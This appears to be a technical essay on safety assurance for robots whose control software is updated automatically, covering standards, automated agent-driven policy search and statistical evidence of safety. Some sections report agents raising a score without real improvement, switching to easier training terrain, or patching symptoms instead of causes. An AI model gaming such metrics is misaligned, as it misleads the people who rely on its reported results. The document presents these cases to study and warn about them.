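# Safety assurance for warehouse, surgical and maintenance robots whose software is improved automatically

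## How warehouse, surgical and maintenance robots are normally assured

Safety assurance means showing, with evidence, that a machine is safe enough for a stated use. Robot makers have mostly done this once per design. They study how the robot could injure someone, build in protections, test them, and release a fixed version that stays in service for years. The people who buy the robot, work beside it or undergo surgery with it rely on that evidence, usually without seeing it.

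A robot's control policy is the software that turns its sensor readings into movements, and it is the part the maker can most easily change after release. It may be code written by a programmer or a neural network trained on examples. In a robot that unloads boxes, the control policy takes a camera image and outputs which box to pick, where to grip it and what path the arm should follow. The maker can install a new policy over the network in minutes without changing any motor or sensor.

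### Three robots and the people near them

A typical warehouse robot is an arm, bolted to the floor or mounted on a wheeled base, that lifts boxes off a pallet and sets them on a conveyor. Workers come close to it when they bring a fresh pallet, clear a jam or pick up a fallen box. The arm can hit them, trap them against the conveyor or drop a load on them, and if the base has wheels, it can also run into them.

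Stopping the arm removes most of this danger, but not all of it. In *Handling change during operation*, Fogliazza, Calegari and colleagues studied a demonstration factory cell that a robot shared with people. They saw the most dangerous situations during and after emergency states, when the robot had suspended all movement. Most of these emergency states followed harmless entries into the shared space that cautious safety rules treated as dangerous. The worst were those that forced a reset of the whole cell, because the arm could have stopped with a load where a person might be. They concluded that limiting access was probably the most important precaution. They studied only one manufacturing demonstrator, but a pallet arm that halts with a box in its gripper poses the same problem.

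A surgeon operates a surgical robot such as the da Vinci with hand controls at a console, and the robot's arms repeat the surgeon's movements with instruments inside the patient. An instrument can cut the wrong tissue, burn it or press too hard, and an arm can hit the patient from outside, or a nurse or assistant at the table. The patient is under anaesthetic and cannot move away. Stopping the robot is not always safe either, because a robot that freezes halfway through a cut may leave the patient bleeding. Guzman, Marwaha and colleagues, in *Regulating Digital Surgery to Balance Safety and Innovation*, point out that AI in surgery guides irreversible actions in real time, leaving no pause for someone to check and correct its recommendations.

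Maintenance robots inspect or repair other equipment. Some cling to an aircraft fuselage, a pipeline or a boiler wall and crawl along it, looking for cracks with an ultrasonic probe. Others drill, grind or weld. Often nobody is nearby, which is a large part of the reason for using a robot. In a hangar, though, mechanics may be working underneath, and the robot can fall on them or hit them with a tool. In a gas plant, a spark can start a fire. The hardest harm to guard against comes from a latent defect, a fault that the robot leaves in the equipment and that shows only later. If the robot misses a crack or drills a hole slightly too wide, it can endanger passengers or plant staff months afterwards.

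### Hazards, safety functions and the assurance case

A hazard is any possible source of harm, such as a robot's swinging arm or the box it carries. Risk combines how badly a hazard could hurt someone with how likely that is. In a risk assessment, the designer sets out what the robot is for and who will be near it, lists the hazards, estimates the risk of each and decides which risks are too high. The designer then reduces those risks in a fixed order, starting with safer design (a lighter arm, a lower top speed), then adding safeguards, and finally giving users warnings and instructions. The International Organization for Standardization, ISO (2023), repeats this order in ISO 13849-1, its standard on safety controls.

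Many safeguards depend on a safety function, which is one whose failure could immediately increase the risk of injury. A common example is stopping when a person comes near. The designer has to specify such a function precisely. According to DGUV's *Fourth Edition of EN ISO 13849-1*, a guide from Germany's statutory accident insurers, the specification includes a title, the event that triggers the function, the reaction that brings the machine to a safe state, and the reliability required. For a pallet arm, the title might be "protective stop", the trigger a floor scanner detecting a person within two metres, the reaction halting the arm while it holds its load, and the required reliability performance level d, on a scale explained below.

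The results go into an assurance case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. The main claim for the pallet arm could be that workers can enter the loading area without serious injury. It would rest on narrower claims that the scanner detects a person in dark clothing, that the arm stops within the distance allowed, and that the gripper holds a 20-kilogram box through a sudden stop. A test report or calculation supports each narrower claim. Some of these claims hardly depend on the control policy, but the gripper claim does, because the policy chooses where to grip.

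### What the standards require

ISO 10218 is the main safety standard for industrial robots, and the current editions of both its parts date from 2025. Part 1 (ISO, 2025) sets requirements for the robot as its manufacturer sells it, including emergency and protective stops, speed monitoring, limits on stopping distance, and the means to keep a distance from people or limit the force of contact. Part 2 (ISO, 2025) covers the "robot application", which is the robot together with its gripper, the workpieces, the supporting machinery and the task program. The integrator, the company that puts the robot into use on a site, is mainly responsible for meeting the Part 2 requirements.

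The new edition of Part 2 emphasizes the application over the robot because the same arm poses different risks depending on what it handles. ISO's examples include a box of paper tissues and a hot metal bolt. For the same reason, ISO no longer uses the term "collaborative robot" and holds that only an application can be validated for work alongside people. The application includes the task program, which is traditionally a written list of motions. A learned control policy is not quite that, but it does the same job. If it counts as a task program, a new policy changes what the integrator assessed, even if the hardware stays the same.

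ISO 13849-1, now in its fourth edition, covers how reliably a machine's controls carry out a safety function. It defines five performance levels, from a to e, based on how often per hour the function may fail dangerously. Level d corresponds to less than one dangerous failure per million hours. The previous robot standards required level d for almost every safety function. According to IBF Solutions, a machinery-safety firm, the 2025 edition of those standards gives each safety function its own default level, which the designer can accept or replace after a thorough risk assessment. ISO concedes that any method of estimating risk gives varying results because the criteria are partly subjective, so two competent designers may choose different levels for the same stop function.

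ISO 13849-1 covers only the safety-related part of a machine's control system, which can be separate from the rest of the controls or built into them. If the safety controller is separate, a new control policy can leave the protective stop unchanged. If the same computer runs both the control policy and the protective stop, someone has to show that the stop is unchanged.

For surgical robots, the corresponding standard is IEC 80601-2-77, from the International Electrotechnical Commission. IEC (2019) sets requirements for "basic safety", roughly that the equipment does not shock, burn or crush anyone, and for "essential performance", the clinical functions whose loss would put the patient at unacceptable risk. Making the instrument tip follow the surgeon's hand is a likely example of such a function. The version in force is the 2019 edition as amended by IEC (2023). National standards bodies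 are voting on a draft second edition, according to ISO's *IEC/DIS 80601-2-77*.

Maintenance robots fit these documents worst. Part 2 of ISO 10218 names warehousing as an industrial environment, but it does not apply to airborne or underwater robots, and it leaves out the hazards of nuclear sites, potentially explosive surroundings and arms that travel on mobile platforms. Many inspection and repair robots work under these conditions. An arm on a fixed stand in a hangar may well be in scope, but ISO wrote the requirements to protect operators near the robot, not people who might later be harmed by a badly drilled hole in a wing.

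### How much surgical robots do by themselves

A warehouse arm normally runs without anyone guiding its movements. Surgical robots vary much more, and researchers rate their autonomy on a scale from 0 to 5, which *Toward autonomous robotic-assisted and microrobotic surgery* traces to Yang and colleagues. Level 0 means manual tools with no robot. The best count of products at each level comes from Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*. They screened 37,981 records of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which clears medical devices for sale, and found 49 surgical robots cleared between 2015 and 2023. The table gives their count, and its descriptions of levels 4 and 5 follow *Palpation sensing for robotic-assisted surgery*.

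| Level | Who does what | Robots | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, robot assistance | The surgeon controls the robot continuously | 42 (86%) | da Vinci |
| 2, task autonomy | The robot carries out a preprogrammed action for one task | 4 (8%) | AquaBeam, which removes prostate tissue with a waterjet once the treatment map is complete |
| 3, conditional autonomy | The robot generates a plan for the individual patient and carries it out under supervision | 3 (6%) | TSolution One, which mills bone for knee and hip surgery while the surgeon watches |
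| 4, high autonomy | The robot plans and executes sequences with minimal human input | 0 | None |
| 5, full autonomy | The robot performs entire procedures independently | 0 | None |

*Surgery 4.0* (Gumbs, Croner and Couffinhal, 2026) still places most robotic surgery at level 1. *The robotic PIANO*, a newer review of surgeon-controlled robotics, mentions experimental systems that have joined sections of intestine under supervision and in controlled conditions, which falls short of managing an operation. The number of robotic systems authorised by the FDA has grown slightly, to more than 50, according to *FDA robotic medical device workshop focuses on safety and promise*, a report from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals.

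The levels are less exact than they look in the table. Gumbs and colleagues put robotic bone milling at level 4 and Lee and colleagues put it at level 3, though the robots do the same thing in both accounts. Gumbs and colleagues emphasize that the machine removes the bone rather than a hand, while for Lee and colleagues the key point is that the surgeon still reviews the plan and decides what the robot may carry out. Both facts matter for assurance, but neither shows how dangerous the robot is, since a level 2 robot near an artery may be riskier than a level 3 robot that transplants hair.

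A robot's level also does not show whether its software learned its behaviour. The milling robots follow a programmed sequence. In their FDA submissions, makers reported machine learning for only two of the 49 robots, where it helped with tasks such as steering the camera, measuring, and matching the patient's anatomy to the robot's coordinates. Makers of three more advertised machine learning that the FDA's public summaries did not mention. Lee and colleagues did not investigate why. They also found clinical test data for only 19 of the 49, because most robots reached the market through a route that requires the maker to show that a new device is substantially equivalent to an older one.

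### Assess, freeze, release, reassess

All these robots usually go through much the same sequence before they start work. The maker assesses and tests a design, then freezes it by giving the hardware and software a version number and filing the test results under that number. A surgical robot then goes to a regulator. In September 2026 the FDA published 50 pages of draft guidance on what makers should submit before sale. Kelly (2026) reported in *FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots* that the topics range from system delays and instrument control to software, clinical data and training. An industrial arm goes to an integrator, who assesses the whole installation and tests it on site. The integrator also checks the settings of the safety functions, because a speed limit may not protect people if someone has entered the wrong number.

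After release, maintenance staff try to keep the robot unchanged. Anyone who wants to alter it, for example with a heavier gripper or an update, is supposed to return to the risk assessment and work out which of the old results still apply. An update here means any change to the control policy, from a new setting to a retrained network. The reassessment is manageable if it comes up once a year.

Suppose a hypothetical fleet of 1,000 warehouse arms unloads pallets, with each arm working 20 hours a day and receiving a new control policy every week. The policies come from automated search, in which software proposes changes, tests them and keeps those that score best. Each version runs for 140 hours on each arm, or 140,000 hours across the fleet, before the next replaces it. In a year, the arms work 7.3 million hours under 52 versions.

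If the protective stop on every arm only just meets performance level d, the fleet could have up to about seven dangerous stop failures a year. Each failure injures someone only if a person is in the way at the time. If the stop is separate from the control policy, this estimate still holds from week to week as the policy changes. The rate of dropped boxes does depend on the policy, so version 31 could drop twice as many as version 30 even if the stops work perfectly.

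The rules for medical devices are also written for products that do not change. Gumbs and colleagues observe that the EU's Medical Device Regulation assumes a device remains stable once certified, and Guzman and colleagues observe that regulators designed today's device classes for products with fixed functions. A test report describes the version that was tested. People accept it as evidence about the robot in use because they assume that robot is still the same version.

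## What it means for software to improve a robot

A new version of a control policy may come from an engineer who changed one number, or from a program that rewrote the robot's training code and tried out the results overnight while no one was there. To judge how much of the old evidence to trust, an assessor needs to know who or what chose the change and who, if anyone, looked at it before the robot moved.

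In practice, one version of a robot's software improves on another when it scores higher on some measure, and someone has to choose that measure. A new version can make a pallet arm move more boxes per hour but also drop more boxes.

### Four kinds of update

The most familiar kind of improvement is an engineer's patch. Suppose the pallet arm keeps crushing soft boxes. An engineer finds the cause and lowers the grip force in the code. A colleague reviews the change before the company releases it, perhaps a month later. Engineers can change anything this way, including the safety limits. They have a reason for each change, so an assessor can ask them what the change was supposed to do and which tests it could affect.

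In scheduled retraining, engineers choose among recordings of what the robots saw and did, and a training program, rather than a person, uses them to adjust the network's weights, the numbers inside it that determine its output. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, describes an example with a fleet of robots that open drawers. When an operator takes over from a failing robot, the recording of the takeover is added to the training data. After retraining, the new policy is tested against the frozen previous version on drawers that neither saw in training, some at the site where the robots had failed and some elsewhere. The new version then goes through replay tests and a staged release, in which it must meet conditions before it reaches more robots. Engineers can run this cycle every few days or every few months.

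Learning during operation shortens the improvement cycle to hours. In *Learning while Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained one policy on 16 two-armed robots while the robots restocked groceries, brewed tea and did six other jobs. Each attempt earned a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. A central program combined these results with older recordings, adjusted the policy's weights and periodically sent the new weights to the robots. The policy reached an average success rate of 95%, typically after a few hours of running on the robots.

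*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) extends the idea to 96 robots. People still reset the scene after each attempt and label it a success or a failure, but they no longer demonstrate the right movements. For each failure, a program takes up to three seconds of camera images and joint positions from shortly before the attempt ended, and searches the recorded successes for similar moments. It then trains the policy more heavily on what the successful robots did at those moments. On a phone-packaging task, the success rate rose from 79.2% to 98.3%, measured over 120 trials on two robots that had contributed no training data. While learning continues, robots may be running different versions of the policy, so it can be hard to say which version the fleet is using.

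The fourth kind is automated search, in which software selects the changes to try. A search program may adjust a few settings, or a coding agent may rewrite the control code, the training method or the reward. The search can also retrain a network as one of its experiments, so it can include the other kinds of update. An engineer who asks for a faster grasp may get a candidate that achieves it by a method nobody considered.

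| Kind of update | Who proposes the change | What may change | How often | Who approves it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer's patch | An engineer | Anything, including safety limits | Typically weeks or months apart | Colleagues and the company's release process |
| Scheduled retraining | A training program, using data that people chose | Network weights | Every few days to every few months | People, after a comparison with the old version |
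| Learning during operation | A training program, using the robots' latest attempts | Network weights | Within hours | The training system, under rules that people set beforehand |
| Automated search | Software, often a coding agent | Settings, code, weights and reward; also limits, unless people lock them | A new candidate every few minutes or hours | A verifier's score, with or without a person's final decision |

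The table shows typical arrangements, and a company can combine them differently. It could run an automated search every night and still have an engineer decide each promotion.

### How ENPIRE searches on real robots

*ENPIRE* (Xiao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail an automated search on physical robots. The team, from NVIDIA, Carnegie Mellon University and the University of California, Berkeley, built eight identical stations, each with two robot arms, cameras, a workstation and its own coding agent. The robots had to push a T-shaped block into a target position (Push-T), put pins into 4-millimetre holes, seat graphics processors in a motherboard, and cut a zip tie with scissors.

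In the first stage, people and agents build the setting for the search, which consists of a verifier, a scene-reset program, and limits on where and how the arms may move.

To create the verifier, a person records a few minutes of successes and failures and states how accurate and fast the program must be. The agent then writes the program and tests it on labelled recordings, which the agent may study but not train on. One verifier checks from two camera angles whether the strap of a zip tie has passed through the head, because a miss can look like a success from one side. The verifier for pin insertion combines the camera image with the depth of the pin and the force on the gripper.

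The reset program puts the objects back after each attempt. For the more delicate tasks, it also starts the robot at the hard part, for example with a pin held above the hole, so that the policy practises only the insertion. If an arm crosses a movement limit, the attempt counts as a failure and the scene resets.

People assess all three parts, and then the team freezes them so that the agents can use but not change them during the search. Because agents wrote much of this code, human control at this point depends on the examples people recorded, the requirements they set and how carefully they checked the result. If the verifier accepts a half-inserted pin, the search will favour policies that leave pins half inserted.

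The second stage runs without people:

1. The agent reads the task, the logs and published research, and proposes a change that might raise the success rate.
2. It edits the training code or writes control code directly. It might make the policy imitate recorded demonstrations, learn by trial and error, or do both.
3. It runs the new policy on the robot, where the verifier scores each attempt and the reset program prepares the next.
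4. It studies the scores, videos and sensor readings, and decides whether to keep the change.
5. It uploads its code to a shared repository, where the agents at the other stations can copy or merge it.

Xiao and colleagues turned off the prompts that normally require a person to approve each command, and no person approved the individual experiments. They also gave the agents unrestricted internet access. Each agent had to work within a single code repository and reached the robot through a local server with a few commands, such as starting an attempt or returning the arms to their resting position.

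The agents were instructed to reach a 100% success rate over every 50 consecutive attempts, but a robot that fails a few per cent of the time can still succeed 50 times in a row. The team's record of one pin-insertion run lists at least 76 ideas, a few of which produced most of the gain. The best, which kept the learned policy close to the recorded demonstrations, added 10.8 percentage points, while a change to how much data the training program processed at once added 0.9. To find out why the final policy works, an assessor would have to go through this whole history, including the ideas that failed.

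### What the 99% success rate means

The agents developed policies that succeeded 99% of the time on tasks such as Push-T, pin insertion and cutting a zip tie. Xiao and colleagues count the robot as successful if it completes the task within eight retries, because they wanted to measure recovery from mistakes as well as precision.

With eight retries, a policy that worked only 40% of the time would still complete the task in 99% of cases if every try were independent, because the chance of nine failures in a row is 0.6 to the ninth power, or about 1%. The real retries were not independent, since the robot could respond to what had just gone wrong, so readers cannot calculate how often the first try worked from the 99% figure.

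How much success on the first try matters depends on the robot. A pallet arm that misses its grip can usually try again and lose only a few seconds, unless it has dropped the box on someone. Maintenance and surgical robots cannot undo a drilled hole or a cut, so for them the first-try success rate is more useful, along with a record of what happened in the failed attempts.

Adding robots made the search faster. With eight stations instead of one, the time to solve Push-T fell from roughly five hours to two, and the time for pin insertion fell from more than an hour and a half to about 40 minutes. Eight times the equipment made Push-T only about two and a half times faster, partly because the agents spent more of their time reading each other's work and less running the robots. Even so, a group with this equipment could produce a new control policy for a small task in an afternoon.

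The search was less reliable on hardware than in simulation. Xiao and colleagues tested Codex with GPT-5.5, Claude Code with Opus 4.7, and Kimi Code with K2.6. All three coding agents solved a simulated version of Push-T by writing rules for seeing and moving the block, but two failed on the real table. Friction and the robot's movements varied between trials, so the same code did not always have the same effect. The companies behind these agents have since released stronger models, which might do better, but physical conditions still vary in ways that a simulated test can miss.

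### What other agents have changed

Several other studies from 2026 gave coding agents a different part of the robot to work on. In *Agent-Driven Autonomous Reinforcement Learning Research* (Khandelwal and Gupta, 2026), an agent tuned the training of a four-legged robot that walks over rough ground. In *Make Code as Policy Great Again* (Ge, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), one agent wrote tools, such as a routine for picking up and placing an object, and another agent chose which tool to use. In *EmbodiedEvo* (Li, Chi and colleagues, 2026), an agent practised a task in one scene and saved what it learned for other agents. *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examined what helps an agent repair its own control code, using about 28,000 attempts across nine tasks.

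| Study | What the agents changed | Real robots | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khandelwal and Gupta, March | Reward, training terrain and simulator code | None | A person set the agenda; the simulator often hung |
| Xiao and colleagues, June | Training code, network weights and control code | Eight two-armed stations | People had to help build the verifier and reset; two of three agents failed Push-T |
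| Ge and colleagues, September | Tools and the instructions for using them | One two-armed system | An author guided revisions; 3 or 10 trials per task; no force control |
| Li and colleagues, October | Saved code and written advice | None | Poor results on tasks that need precise contact |
| Chen and colleagues, November | Control code | None | Agents misread the causes of failures and planned poorly around obstacles |

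The walking robot shows that a score can rise without any improvement in the behaviour it is meant to measure. Over more than 70 experiments, the agent reduced the robot's error in following a commanded speed to 0.263. When the agent later gave more weight to the part of the reward for following commands, the total reward rose from about 153 to 174, but the speed error worsened to 0.282. An automated search that kept the version with the highest reward would have kept the worse policy. Another type of policy in the same study got through most of its trials without falling because it stood still.

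The agent also switched the robot's training terrain to a mixture of rough ground and slopes, because terrain with boxes and stair-like shapes repeatedly froze the simulator. The switch was sensible and let more runs finish, but the simulator still froze often, and the eleventh of the fourteen rounds of experiments was the first in which every run finished. Because of the switch, the best scores come from easier ground than the project started with and are not evidence that the robot can climb stairs. Khandelwal and Gupta describe the change openly, but in a fully automatic process someone would have to look for it.

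Chen and colleagues examined how well agents diagnose failures. Several models started with success rates between 43% and 45%. After two rounds of feedback, Claude Opus 5 reached 74% at its highest effort setting, while GPT-6 Astra reached only 48%. At a slightly lower effort setting, Opus 5 reached 81%, close to the 82% success rate of programs written by people. An agent's initial success rate is therefore a poor predictor of how well it will repair its own work.

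In one task, a robot had to hang up a wrench and kept missing. Agents that received a report only at the end of each attempt kept changing the final reaching movement, because that was where the miss appeared. The error came earlier, in the program's estimate of where the wrench's ring was. These agents succeeded in 7% of new scenes. Agents whose report covered each step, including what the program had inferred from the camera image, succeeded in 90%.

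Some repairs fixed a failure without fixing its cause. In one task, a robot had to place a long syringe through a narrow opening. Of the 19 programs that agents first wrote without expert help, 17 carried or released the syringe lying flat across the opening. With feedback, agents often learned to turn the syringe upright and lower it from above, but they tended to use fixed heights and retries, whereas the human-written program calculated where the syringe might hit something. A fixed height that works in every scene the agent tried can still fail with a taller container.

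Ge et al. and Li et al. left the weights of their AI models unchanged, yet the robots' behaviour changed considerably. After practice, Li et al.'s agents saved reusable code and written advice, such as to wait until a demonstration has finished before moving. New agents then received both as read-only files. With GPT-6 Astra as the agent, the success rate in unfamiliar scenes rose from 8.5% to 30.2%. A maker that recorded only the model's weights would list the system as the same version before and after this change. The written advice is also part of the control policy, so changing a sentence in it counts as an update.

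The practice did not always help. When GPT-5.6 Sol, a weaker model, wrote its own notes, its success rate fell from 3.2% to 2.5%, but the rate rose to 12% when it received Astra's notes. Precise contact remained difficult even with good notes. In the full evaluation, Astra succeeded in 13% of the tasks that demanded precision. In one attempt, the robot picked up a key correctly but dropped it while passing it between its hands.

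Of these four groups, only Ge and colleagues report tests on hardware. Their two-armed system served hot dogs and poured blocks in all ten trials of each task, and folded clothes in eight of ten. The programming agent produced the folding tool by revising an existing pick-and-place tool seven times, while one of the authors told it what to fix. Much of the skill still lay in knowing where to grip the cloth. In simulation, agents using the final tool folded a shirt in only 5 of 40 attempts, while a person choosing the gripping points succeeded in 4 of 5.

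### Why resets and verifiers matter

These searches depend on being able to try something, find out whether it worked, and start again. In *Embodied First Exam*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on 391 simulated tasks. It solved 77% when it could read the exact state of the simulation and reset it without limit, but only 30% when it had just the robot's sensors and, in most cases, no resets. Further tests showed that the resets helped it more than exact object positions did.

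One way around the problem is to search in simulation and move only the finished program to the robot, which avoids thousands of failed attempts on the robot itself. In *RESET* (2026), a coding agent revises a control program in a simulated copy of the task, which resets itself and scores each attempt with a program the agent cannot edit. The control program may use only information available to the physical robot, such as camera images and joint positions, so it can run on the real robot without changes. The control program averaged 97% in unseen simulated layouts, but it still has to perform as well with real friction and objects.

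A warehouse is closer to laboratory conditions than the other two workplaces. A scale or barcode scanner can often confirm that a box arrived, and the next box provides another trial. *Physical AI* notes more generally that learning from fleet data has worked best where success is easy to detect, because robots can then label their own attempts. However, the scanner would not detect that a box had narrowly missed someone's foot, so even a warehouse needs a separate way to measure safety.

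In surgery, the result may not be clear for weeks, and nobody can restore a patient to their original condition for another trial. A maintenance robot can confirm that it drilled a hole, but a defect may appear only after months of use. A developer could make the search practical by running it on artificial tissue or scrap metal and installing only the finished version, but the verifier would then measure success on the substitute rather than on patients or equipment in service.

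### What companies do in working fleets

Scheduled retraining has been part of commercial warehouse robotics for some time. Wessling wrote in an undated article for the trade publication The Robot Report that Amazon retrained Robin, its package-sorting arm, every few days on new fleet data and hoped to release updates several times a week. The programme was at an early stage, with only a small number of the robots in use.

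Amazon Science's *Robin deals with a world where things are changing all around it*, the company's own account, describes how some of the training data was collected. When the vision software had low confidence in its classification of a package, the system automatically sent the image to a person, who supplied the correct label, and then added the labelled image to the training data. Neither this process nor the planned release rate means that software chose which version to install without human involvement.

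*Learning to Optimize Package Picking for Large-Scale, Real-World Robot Induction* (Li, Keipour and colleagues, 2025) reports Amazon's test of a learned method for choosing where to grip a package. Over more than 2 million picks, the method reduced failed picks by 20% compared with one based on hand-written rules. The trial took place in test cells that resembled the setting where Robin operates. It is good evidence that a learned method can outperform a rule-based one at scale, but it did not test continual updates.

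Other companies have the data for frequent retraining. *Cortex 2.0* (2026) reports more than 500 million recorded interactions from robots in warehouses, from which the developers selected 10 million to train their model. *Nomagic puts an AI brain into live warehouse robots* (Constantin, 2026) reports a claim by Nomagic, which makes warehouse picking robots, that its learned model halved the number of times people in live warehouses had to step in because of a robot. This is the company's own claim, and the drop could result from one good release as easily as from constant updating.

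AI is also entering ordinary engineering. Dexory is building it into the development of its warehouse robots to shorten development times and make the products more reliable, according to MHW Magazine's *Dexory turns to engineering AI to speed up warehouse robot development* (July 2026). If engineers still choose and approve each change, AI just helps them deliver their own patches sooner. But there could be more patches than a yearly reassessment can handle.

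These accounts document automatic data collection and frequent retraining in warehouses, but they do not establish that any warehouse fleet lets software deploy its own candidate updates without a person's approval. The evidence for coding agents that rewrite control policies comes from laboratories and simulators. Xiao et al. and Ge et al. used real robots, but neither group updated a robot that was working for a customer.

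Much less is known about surgical and maintenance fleets. Lee and colleagues found that makers reported machine learning in only two of 49 surgical robots, but this describes the software when it was cleared, up to 2023, and not how makers have updated it since. None of the agent-driven studies involved operating on tissue or repairing equipment in service. Packing a syringe and inserting a pin require some of the same precision, but mistakes in the laboratory are less serious because a bent pin can be thrown away.

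## Which safety evidence still holds after an update

Suppose the maker of the pallet arm wants to replace version 30 of its control policy with version 31. It has a thick file of test reports and operating records on version 30 and almost nothing on version 31. Few engineers would throw the file away, and their reason for keeping it comes down to three premises:

1. Version 30 was safe.
2. The change from version 30 to version 31 is small.
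3. Small changes to a control policy have small effects on what the robot does.

If all three premises are true, version 31 is about as safe as version 30. The first is only as reliable as the file, and the second depends on how one measures a change. The conclusion depends most on the third, which is reasonable for some updates and wrong for others.

An engineer who lowers the grip force for soft boxes can search the code for everything that uses that number and see that the path planner does not, so the old planner tests still apply. The change could still have a serious effect, such as dropping a heavy box, but the engineer knows where to look for it. Even code can behave unexpectedly, and Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021) accept in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement & Statistical Evidence* that a small change can radically reduce reliability,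 though they consider this rare.

Retraining a network has no such boundary, because the same weights process every box. Training it on soft boxes also changes the weights it uses for heavy ones. Each weight may change only slightly, and the engineer could not tell from a list of the changes which boxes the arm now grips differently. In most cases, the engineer has to run the new policy to find out.

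Two changes with the same aim can differ in how much safe behavior they preserve. *Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving* (2026) started from a driving policy that was safe in 1,464 of 1,708 scenarios. A selective edit, which intervened mainly where the original policy was unsafe, kept 1,451 of those 1,464 scenarios safe and made 117 of the other 244 safe. A comparison policy kept only 871 of the 1,464 safe.

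Even the careful edit made 13 safe scenarios unsafe. A maker who looked only at the total number of safe scenarios would have missed them, because it rose by 104. For this reason, *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2026) recommends checking each task separately as well as the overall score.

According to Salako and colleagues, IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics and software, accepts past operation as evidence only for an identical system under identical conditions, so evidence from before even a small change doesn't count. They think this wastes relevant evidence. If a robot were updated weekly, its developers would have to start collecting operating evidence again each week.

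### Tracing what a change affects

Engineers usually use change impact analysis to decide which evidence still holds after an update. They list what changed, trace each changed part to the claims in the assurance case that rely on it, and label each piece of evidence. One method described in *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines* (2025) uses the labels reuse, recheck and revise. The list should cover more than software changes. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) includes recalibrated sensors, new tools and payloads, and new groups of users.

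For an update that changes only the control policy, the evidence about the three robots sorts roughly like this:

| Evidence | Does it depend on the policy? | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical end stops and motor torque limits | No | Still holds |
| Electrical insulation of a surgical instrument | No | Still holds |
| Protective stop on a separate controller | The circuit does not; the stopping distance depends on speed and load | Holds if the new policy keeps to the speeds and loads tested |
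| Gripper test with a 20-kilogram box | Yes, the policy chooses where to grip | Redo |
| Accuracy of a bone-milling robot's cuts | Yes | Redo |
| Crack-detection trial | Partly, through the way the robot moves the probe | Depends on the new motion |
| Hours of operation without an injury | Yes, to an unknown degree | In doubt |

A study of a factory cell by Fogliazza and colleagues gives some practical support for the top of the table. Fixed safety rules in the robot's controller responded safely even to conditions that nobody had considered in the risk assessment, with some loss of efficiency. The surroundings changed in that cell rather than the policy, but rules of this kind do not depend on why the robot is doing something unexpected.

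An update can change how much movement a safety limit allows, even if the limit itself stays the same. Many networks output numbers on an abstract scale, which other software converts into real movements using statistics from the training data. Luo and colleagues point out that updating those statistics shifts the scale, so engineers must recheck any bound stated in the old units. Suppose a limit of 0.5 on that scale used to mean 25 centimetres per second. After retraining on faster movements, it might mean 40, and checking the safety code for changes would not reveal the difference.

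The analysis also depends on someone drawing the links correctly. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for assuring AI systems, sets default rules for how much evidence each kind of change should void. In its worked example, which uses invented data, a major change to the AI model voids one of four pieces of evidence, requires a retest or review of two others, and doesn't affect the fourth. A change to the model's written instructions affects none of them. That default would be a mistake for the robots in *EmbodiedEvo*, whose behaviour depends partly on written advice.

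### How long a new version must run without harm

Makers would most like to keep the hours of safe operation, because these take longest to replace. A short calculation shows how long.

Let p be the probability that a single trial ends in a harmful failure, and assume that it is the same for every trial and that the trials are independent. The probability of n trials without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim something with 95% confidence, an assessor looks for the value of p at which such a clean record would be only 5% likely:

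(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. If p were any larger, the chance of seeing no failures would have been less than 5%. This zero-failure bound works the same way for hours as for trials.

The fleet therefore needs to run for about 3 million hours without a harmful event to show that the pallet arms cause fewer than one per million hours. At 20,000 hours a day, this takes 150 days, and the policy has to stay the same throughout. A single harmful event in that time would raise the requirement to about 4.7 million hours, or 237 days.

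With weekly updates, each version accumulates only 140,000 hours of operation. A week without harmful events supports an upper bound of about 2 events per 100,000 hours, which is roughly 21 times the target rate. A version that caused one harmful event every 100,000 hours, ten times the acceptable rate, would still have a 25% chance of getting through the week without one.

A full year of data can put a limit only on the average rate of harm across the 52 versions. If the fleet worked all 7.3 million hours without harm, that average would be below about 0.4 per million hours. But one of those versions could still have been dangerous and happened to cause no harm during its week of use. The average also does not measure the safety of the version due next Monday.

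Surgical robots collect evidence much more slowly. To show that a new version harms fewer than one patient in 1,000, a maker would need about 3,000 operations without harm.

The assumptions behind the bound can make these figures too favourable. All the arms run the same policy, so a supplier's new shrink-wrap could cause errors in hundreds of them on the same morning. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows that when test results may depend on each other, a long run of successes can eventually reduce a cautious assessor's confidence if the assessor started with weak evidence. This is because a system that is slightly too unreliable could produce the same run when its tests resemble each other.

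The records also need to show what kind of failure occurred. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) studies software that decides whether to intervene when a vehicle may be in danger. It shows that records which count failures without separating missed dangers from false alarms can lead to dangerously optimistic claims, even when the assessor tries to use them cautiously. A warehouse that logs only "stop fault" has the same problem, because the entry doesn't show whether the robot failed to stop or stopped unnecessarily.

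### Carrying confidence from one version to the next

The zero-failure bound for version 31 uses no evidence from version 30. Littlewood, Strigini, Zhao and others have used conservative Bayesian inference to work out how much confidence in the old version an assessor may carry over to the new one. An ordinary Bayesian analysis needs a complete prior, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate before testing starts, and hardly anyone can justify one. The conservative method needs only a few defensible beliefs and uses the most pessimistic prior that fits them.

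In *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (2020), Littlewood, Salako and colleagues studied how to assess the reliability of a new version that engineers think is better than the old one. In one example, the assessor is 99% sure that the old version fails on fewer than one in 1,000 demands, and 90% sure that the new version is no worse. A demand is an occasion on which the software has to act, such as when a person steps in front of a robot arm.

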